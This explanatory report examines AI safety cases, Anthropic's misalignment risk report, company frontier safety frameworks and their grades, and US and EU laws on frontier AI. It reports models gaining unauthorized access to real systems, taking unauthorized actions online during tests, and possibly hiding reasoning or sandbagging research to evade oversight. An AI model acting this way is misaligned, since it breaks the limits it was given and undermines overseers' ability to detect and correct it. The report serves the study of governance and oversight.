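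Risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

It applies the formula separately to known misalignment, to unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations ("pervasive"), and to unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations ("context-dependent"). The overall argument rests on eight claims.

| Claim | Anthropic's judgment | Main support |
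|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong "covert capabilities", meaning they can work against oversight without being noticed | Unlikely | In tests, models are bad at hiding their reasoning and disguising their actions |
| 2. Known misalignment will cause catastrophic harm | Low expected harm | The misbehavior seen so far looks like overzealous attempts to complete a task |
| 3. Severe pervasive misalignment exists but is unknown | Very unlikely | Anthropic has not seen it in earlier models with similar training, and expects it would be easy to notice |
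| 4. Unknown context-dependent misalignment will cause catastrophic harm | Low expected harm, with less confidence than claim 3 | Current models probably could not carry out all the necessary steps |
| 5. Anthropic would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | A model would probably need many attempts, and Anthropic would catch at least one |
| 6. Anthropic would prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Little direct support; the argument leans on claim 3 |
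| 7. The eight pathways cover the important dangers | Sufficiently | Anthropic looked for others and found none that it thought important |
| 8. Someone has deliberately made a model misaligned | Low risk | It would be hard to hide, and few people would want a catastrophe |

In Clymer and colleagues' terms, claim 1 is mostly about inability, claim 3 about trustworthiness and claim 5 about control. Anthropic thought the claims probably supported a rating of "very low", but settled on "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain. The February rating had been "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

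Claim 1 matters most because several other claims treat the lack of evidence of severe misalignment as a sign that there is none, which makes sense only if a model could not easily hide it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claim 1 may be false and that many of its other claims would then fail. It also admits that deliberately poor research would be hard to detect, that models' awareness of being tested partly undermines its assessments, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. The report covers risk only from existing models.

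The formula is correct but can also mislead, because its last term has to describe a world in which the company is already badly mistaken. Suppose there is a 1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment (all figures here are invented). If Anthropic would prevent 90% of the resulting harm, the risk is 0.1% of the full harm. But if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to notice it, perhaps because the model is good at hiding it. Anthropic might then prevent only 10% of the harm, and the risk would be 0.9%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects claim 6 for essentially this reason in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

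Mowshowitz also doubts claim 7, because Anthropic prepared its defenses with the eight pathways in mind, and a good defense against those eight is little evidence of protection against a danger it did not think of. He agrees with several of the other claims but would have been inclined to rate the risk as "medium".

Recent events cast some doubt on whether Anthropic would notice a problem. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic found the incidents in a later review of 141,006 test runs, and the office of US Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully answered whether there were others. The incidents happened in outside test environments, so they are only indirect evidence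 about how well Anthropic monitors its own systems. Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, and Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of that test when it published the report.

As a safety case, the report has a detailed argument and a clear scope, but its objective is vague. Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions, so an outsider cannot tell which result would have been unacceptable. No one outside Anthropic had the power to reject the case. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, could have requested an external review but had not.

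Outside reviewers can reach conclusions a company doesn't welcome, even when the company asked for the review. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR could only publish its criticism, whereas a regulator could have required a better argument before the company went any further if the burden of proof had been on the developer.

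### Drugs and aircraft

Drug approval is the best-known rule that keeps products off the market until the company has made its case. In a 2024 paper on an "FDA for AI", Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define because a developer or a user can change a model after the tests. Regulators may be unable to estimate the probability of the possible harms, which can spread well beyond the people who use the product. Responsibility is also divided among the many companies that build, adapt and sell AI systems. Carpenter and Ezell thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could reduce some of these problems.

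Test evidence applies more directly to drugs than to AI models. A drug company tests a pill on several thousand patients, then sells the same pill to similar patients. The AI equivalent would be a narrow safety case for a fixed model in a stated use, but developers generally want to release models for almost any use and keep improving them.

A safety case can fail even for a familiar machine. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military surveillance plane, caught fire in midair over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written the aircraft's safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published from the official inquiry. That inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish"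 and found that it had missed the key dangers.

The Nimrod safety case had taken almost four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, thought the underlying problem was that people assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The work became what Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* calls an exercise in documentation, and it failed to identify the risk of a catastrophic fire from decades-old design flaws.

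Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would focus on how a system might fail. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his principles for them, including that they be short, easy to understand and written in-house. It adds that the military had used safety cases only since 2002, and that industries that had used them for longer had also struggled to do them well.

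"We have not seen severe misalignment in earlier AI models" is the same kind of reasoning as "it has flown for 30 years", but with a much shorter record behind it. Anthropic at least states the assumption openly and gives reasons for it, so others can challenge it.

### Proving a negative

Critics of the rule can object that it is impossible to satisfy, since no number of failed attempts to elicit an ability proves that a model lacks it.

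A safety case only has to prove that the risk is within a limit, not that harm is impossible. A wide margin makes this easier. For example, if a model can do only a simple version of a hacking task, the gap between that and a real attack leaves some room for error in the test. Clymer and colleagues use GPT-2 as an example of a model that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The objection still largely holds for the most capable models. If a system runs for n years without an accident, statisticians can be 95% confident that its yearly accident rate is below about 3/n. Demonstrating Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million this way would take about 30 million accident-free years. A developer therefore has to use argument and expert judgment to show that a system meets the limit, and these are what people dispute.

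Buhl and colleagues think developers should not deploy a very dangerous system if nobody can write an adequate safety case for it. This is consistent with putting the burden of proof on developers, but it would in effect ban some models until safety research improves. Supporters of the rule should say so, because many people who would accept a demand for evidence would not accept a ban.

### Bias, cost and delay

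A developer that wants to release a model will tend to write a safety case that favors release. The engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that evaluators may not notice. The Nimrod safety case failed even though it had an independent adviser, so approval from a second party is not much protection.

Clymer and colleagues would put the model "on trial". A separate group of experts would write a risk case against it, and the two sides would argue before the evaluators, somewhat as outside experts do at the FDA's advisory committee meetings. The regulator would fund the opposing side so that at least as much expert effort goes into finding problems as into dismissing them. For extreme risks, this seems more useful than the liability for false safety claims that Bengio and colleagues proposed, because a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too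 late and the company may be unable to pay. But the opposing experts would need good access to the model, and a regulator that relies on companies for its information could still favor them.

Large companies can also afford safety cases more easily than small ones. Repeating the $1.9 million laboratory trial of novices would add less than 3% to the cost of a $70 million training run, but more than a quarter to that of a $7 million one. Buhl and colleagues reply that only a handful of well-funded developers build frontier models, and that templates and shared standards would reduce the cost. They also suggest that, as the frontier advances, regulators could replace safety cases for older levels of capability with simple rules based on what had worked, which would help companies behind the frontier. A new company trying to compete at the frontier would still face the extra cost, and the requirement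 might protect existing leaders from competition.

Delay is the most serious drawback. In the example with 1,000 models, the strict default holds back 855 safe models to stop 20 dangerous ones, or about 43 for each. If holding back a safe model costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, the rule is worthwhile on average only when a dangerous release would do more than about $43 billion in damage. Shevlane and colleagues' definition of extreme harm starts at hundreds of billions, so the rule would easily be worthwhile. If each delay costs $10 billion, the break-even point rises to about $430 billion, and it is much less clear whether the rule is worthwhile. Drug regulation has faced the same complaint. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 rules had greatly reduced the number of new drugs and left patients worse off overall.

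A developer can release a model later, while nobody can undo a catastrophe, but delay can also do permanent harm, since a person who dies waiting for a treatment does not benefit when it arrives. Shortening the delay and limiting what it covers would reduce this harm. A developer that cannot yet justify a general release may be able to justify a limited one, for a few specific uses or for customers it has checked, and widen access as evidence comes in. Weak models would be delayed very little. The delay would mainly affect the most capable models, which may also have the most to offer medicine and science.

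## 2024 to 2025: companies adopt the commitments, and researchers grade them

While governments debated whether to require safety cases, AI companies were writing their own rules. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, and outside researchers had begun to grade the frameworks. The grades were low, partly because the frameworks left so many decisions to the companies themselves.

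### From one policy to twelve

OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Besides the large American developers, the signatories included Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China.

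Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Under the terms, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable" and explain how it had chosen them. If it could not keep the risk below a threshold, it would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". But the thresholds were supposed to be clear enough for someone to tell whether a model had crossed them.

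Four more companies signed the commitments later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu. Signatories had promised to publish a framework by a certain date, so these companies broke the simplest of their commitments. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. In July 2026, Mistral, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba still had no framework, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which is compiled twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale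 risks.

In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and took this as a sign that commitments to safety governance had expanded. They noted that most such measures were still voluntary. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw described risk management frameworks worldwide as immature, with few quantitative benchmarks.

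The early adopters kept revising their frameworks. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and was still applying that version in August 2026, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The version history in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists version 2 in February 2025, version 3 in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026.

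### Three frameworks on the same points

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are among the more developed company frameworks. xAI's August 2025 framework is weaker on most points. The xAI entries below come from METR, Stelling and colleagues, and the Future of Life Institute.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | xAI (August 2025) |
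|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels for each risk | "Critical" levels for most risks, with lower "tracked" levels for some | For misuse, over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage; no equivalent for loss of control |
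| Required safeguards | Depend on the level; detailed lists are only illustrations | A recommended security level for each critical level; other safeguards vary by case | General measures, not matched to levels of capability |
| Delay | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; a halt to development at Critical | No external release until the risk is acceptable; no explicit promise to halt development | xAI "may" temporarily shut a system down |
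| Outside review | Security audits; other testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted | Where Google thinks it appropriate | Optional |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate; a board committee can reverse the decision | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | No defined authority |

OpenAI's thresholds are the most concrete. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI doesn't define "meaningful", but it measures the help against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays fixed as newer AI becomes common. For AI research, one sign of a Critical model is that it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

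Google's highest threshold for AI research is a model that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at a comparable cost. This is close to a threshold that Karnofsky proposed in 2024. Google's threshold for cyberattacks is much vaguer. A model crosses it if it helps enough with major attacks to cause extra expected harm "at severe scale", and Google gives no figure for "severe".

The choice of risks also varies more than the table shows. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it judged that the danger did not meet its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). But the separate document it published to meet its legal duties in California and the EU includes harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). Google had added manipulation to its framework by September 2025 but still calls the threshold exploratory.

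OpenAI treats safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model. To show that its safeguards against malicious users are adequate, it might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even under attack, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Its staff put the evidence in a Safeguards Report, but OpenAI does not specify how strong that evidence must be, beyond requiring that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but concluded that it was not much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance.

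Google is more specific about model theft. It uses RAND's security levels and recommends level 4 for a model that could replace its AI researchers. For a model that greatly helps cyberattackers, it recommends only a strengthened level 2, because it expects defenders to adapt and does not think the extra protection would justify the harm to innovation.

OpenAI's promise to halt is firmer than the others, but it depends on a standard that OpenAI has yet to write. OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and elsewhere it also requires such safeguards during development. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Anthropic's first policy had also left its ASL-4 standard unwritten.

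Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, so it can keep developing a model without them, though it does require adequate security during development. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Version 3.1 is stricter about use inside the company, where Google now also reviews high-risk uses of models that might be able to evade oversight.

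At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends what to do. Senior leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board's safety committee can reverse leadership's decisions, which is a check if the committee learns of the problem in time. The governance section of Google's framework is a single paragraph, which the outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google, if any, could stop a deployment against the executives' wishes.

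xAI's framework is not the weakest on every point. Stelling and colleagues considered its five-step account of how AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon the best published risk model in any of the twelve. xAI also promises to protect whistleblowers. But its description of security amounts to a claim that it has "appropriate" standards.

### When rivals do less

Under its own rules, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's.

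Google considers rivals' models in its ordinary risk assessments rather than under a separate clause of this kind. If similarly capable models are already public and have few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own model would add little risk. It may also accept its existing security as adequate if it matches that of similar models. Google does not promise to announce when such a comparison has affected a decision, so outsiders might not find out.

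Meta promises to stop development if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk. That condition may never apply if a rival's model could enable the same catastrophe. Anthropic's May 2025 policy also allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had already created the danger.

The case for these clauses is that a company gains little by blocking people who can use another model. Google argues that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. A company that adopts them alone still has to pay for them, and its legitimate users still have some requests refused.

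This holds only if dangerous users can switch. Suppose that 100 people ask for help with a weapon (all figures here are invented). One company's filters stop 99% of such requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 50%. If all 100 people use the rival's model, 50 get help, and the first company's filters make no difference. But suppose 20 of them can use only the first company's model. Then about 40 people get help, nearly all from the rival's model. If the first company now relaxes its filters to stop only 60% of requests, they are still stricter than the rival's, but the total rises to 48. OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether such an increase is "meaningful".

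OpenAI included its third condition to prevent a race to the bottom. The condition does stop companies from repeatedly undercutting one another, but it would let all of them settle for safeguards just slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer. Google's version lets a company match that developer's security. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that such conditional promises encourage the race OpenAI wants to avoid. An outside body could reduce the danger by deciding whether a rival's model is comparable and how far the safeguards may fall, but none of these clauses calls for one.

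### The December 2025 grades

In a study at SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from a model of AI risk management based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for a partial treatment with little detail, 50% for a moderate one and 100% for an exemplary one. A phrase such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

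The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analyzing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

| Framework | Finding risks | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
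| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that copies the best existing answer to each criterion and would score three times the median. The gap is especially wide in governance, probably because companies could copy risk committees and internal audits from banks but mostly have not. Even the hypothetical company gets only 39% in risk analysis, which suggests that some of the necessary methods do not exist yet.

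The frameworks shared several failures. Koessler and colleagues had recommended that companies state the risk they would accept as a combination of probability and severity, but no company did. None set a serious numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. No company had a real process for discovering kinds of danger it had not already listed, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

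METR's comparison looks more encouraging than the grades from Stelling and colleagues because METR recorded only whether a framework contained a given element. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Stelling and colleagues graded how clear and binding such policies were. No company scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less.

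The absolute scores matter less than the specific gaps. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious standard, drawn from industries with decades of experience, so a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic had done a third of what safety requires. The ranking also depends on the weights. If governance were excluded, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about three percentage points. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

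Very different promises can also receive the same score. OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" and xAI's statement that it "may temporarily" shut down a system both earned 50% on the criterion about halting, though anyone relying on these companies to stop would much prefer the first. The published quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores are therefore more useful than the totals.

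### Comparing promises with conduct

A company may do more or less than it promises in public. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method would underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that writes well. They also checked whether a process existed but not whether it worked, so a company could earn credit for defining a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor without the necessary expertise.

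A company's score depends heavily on the grading method. Google DeepMind scored one point below Meta in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do beyond their frameworks, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's written commitments were more explicit on some points, which is weak evidence that it was the safer developer.

Little systematic research has examined whether companies kept their promises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) comes closest, but it relied partly on the companies' own survey answers. Anthropic and xAI reported that most of the measures in their frameworks were operational. OpenAI's measures were in progress, and the institute could not determine how far Google DeepMind and Meta had progressed with theirs.

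xAI's case shows why self-reporting is not enough. In its framework, xAI promised to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish those results. A February draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published a month after Grok 4, omitted the thresholds. xAI had also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It may have had good reasons for these changes, but it published no clear explanation.

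The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index assessed companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. No company scored above a C+ overall. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. This seems a little harsh on OpenAI, because although the reviewers objected to its clause about rivals, its framework still contains the instruction to halt at Critical.

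The index also revealed problems that nobody could find by reading a framework. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. No company had run a trial with human novices on the flagship model that the index covered. The institute could not verify the companies' official reports and had to assume they were true, but independent auditors with access to internal records could check them. G42 promises yearly external audits of its compliance. In May 2025 Anthropic promised roughly yearly reviews of whether it had followed its procedures, though not of whether those procedures had kept the risk low.

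Grading a document shows whether anyone could catch the company breaking it. Outsiders could see that xAI had broken its promise on evaluation results because the promise was specific, but almost nothing a company does can violate a statement that it "may consider" a pause. A simple count of broken promises would therefore favor the vaguest companies. Fines may also encourage vagueness. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may" wherever the law leaves the wording to the company.

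## 2024 to 2026: risk assessment becomes a legal duty

Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in the European Union and three American states turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into law. California's first bill would have banned the release of a large model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the governor vetoed it. The later state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the EU lets officials overrule a developer's judgment that its risk is acceptable, and they could not enforce this until August 2026.

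### SB 1047 and unreasonable risk

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, passed the California legislature in late August 2024. It covered models above a compute threshold whose training compute cost more than $100 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from acts by a barely supervised model that would be serious crimes if a person committed them, as well as comparable harms.

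Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down quickly, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing the model or using it, even internally, for anything except training and evaluation, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm. If an "unreasonable risk" remained, the developer could not have done either. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

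Developers could have released models without an official's approval unless the attorney general sued. A court would then have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care, considering the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar companies. Developers would therefore have had to produce evidence about risk, but this requirement is much weaker than the burden of proof that Bengio and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier.

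Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. These fines applied only if a violation had caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred.

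According to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made. The bill also went further than those commitments. The sixteen companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul that May had kept the right to choose their own thresholds, but under SB 1047 a court could have found their choices unreasonable.

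Anthropic objected to exactly this power. In a July letter on an earlier version of the bill, Anthropic (2024) complained that the state could seek large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been harmed. Its own policy was less than a year old and had turned out to be ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product launch. Officials with no experience of building such models, it argued, might simply be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. Anthropic proposed a different arrangement:

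1. Developers of the most expensive models would have to publish a safety protocol, but could decide what to put in it.
2. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly enforce honesty, by checking that companies published their protocols and told the truth about following them.
3. If a catastrophe did occur and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

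Anthropic called the third point the core of its proposal. A laptop manufacturer cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its product, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse. Anthropic therefore thought developers had a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without telling them how, but it is weakest for the worst harms because no company could pay for them.

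The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. It dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. In August, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this.

Other critics were less satisfied. A Reuters report in ThePrint said that Google and Meta had raised concerns and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments but still saw substantial problems with how the bill was constructed.

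Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted any law to rest on empirical evidence about where AI was heading.

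The point about smaller models is stronger now that some frontier models take less training compute than the thresholds in these laws. But it is less convincing as a reason for the veto, because a year later Newsom signed a law that also covers only models above a compute threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue.

### How the ban dropped out

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) took no position on any bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". The state would trust companies to design their own safety practices, require them to disclose what they did, and develop ways to check those disclosures. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, along these lines in July, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

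New York made a similar change within a single bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would still have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act has no such ban, and its maximum fines are a tenth of the original.

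SB 53 closely resembles the first two points of Anthropic's 2024 proposal. Developers write their own frameworks, and the state can penalize developers who break or misrepresent them. SB 53 also allows 15 days for most incident reports, as Anthropic had suggested, whereas SB 1047 allowed 72 hours. But it leaves out the third point. Although ordinary negligence law still applies, SB 53 has no provision directing courts to hold a developer responsible if its framework was poor.

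Anthropic had warned Newsom about this gap in its August letter, writing that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It also wanted firmer incentives, such as stronger liability, private regulators or insurance rules.

### The European procedure

EU law imposes a broader duty. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the Union, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. Because the Act gives little detail on how to fulfill them, independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that declines, as Meta did, still has to show in some other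 way that it complies with the Act.

The code's safety and security chapter turns the usual steps of risk assessment into a procedure:

1. **Identify the risks.** A provider always has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each might come about.
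2. **Analyze them.** The provider tests the model, gathers other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It normally has to bring in independent outside evaluators. It can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it tried and could not find anyone qualified.
3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** The provider compares the results with criteria it set beforehand, which include measurable risk tiers. It has to leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and for improvements after release.
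4. **Apply safeguards.** If a risk is not acceptable, the provider has to add safeguards, or hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, and then assess it again.
5. **Report to the AI Office.** Before release, the provider sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and what would make this reasoning fail. In some cases it can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days late.

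The fifth step is close to a safety case. A company releasing a model with good but incomplete knowledge of virology would have to report its test scores and explain why, given those scores and its safeguards, the risk of a biological attack is acceptable. It would also have to say which new finding would change that conclusion.

But the provider sets its own standard for "acceptable". The code contains no figure for expected deaths and no common capability threshold, so two companies with identical models could both follow the procedure and reach opposite conclusions. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

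Afterwards, the Commission can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to comply with the Act. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can order specific safeguards. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Providers therefore have to produce the evidence, but they may release a model unless the Commission finds grounds to object.

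### The three state laws

The American laws go into less detail about the assessment itself. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its models' weights and responds to incidents. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

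Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. The act closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main addition is a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
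|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk from internal use | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | Regular summaries to the state | Regular summaries to the state | Regular summaries to the state |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
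| Independent audit | Yearly, from 2026 | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |

The rule on internal use is one of the more valuable parts of these laws, because companies now do much of their riskiest work with unreleased models. California requires the assessment to consider whether a model might get around the company's own oversight. The summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are confidential, so the public cannot compare them with what companies announce. In Illinois, they go to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York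 Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange such reports securely over a platform that financial regulators already use.

The Illinois audits will start in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, compares such auditors to accounting firms. An accountant checks whether a company's books are accurate, but not whether its business plan is sensible. An Illinois auditor will likewise check only whether a developer met the law's requirements for its framework, so a company that has promised only to "consider" outside testing could pass easily.

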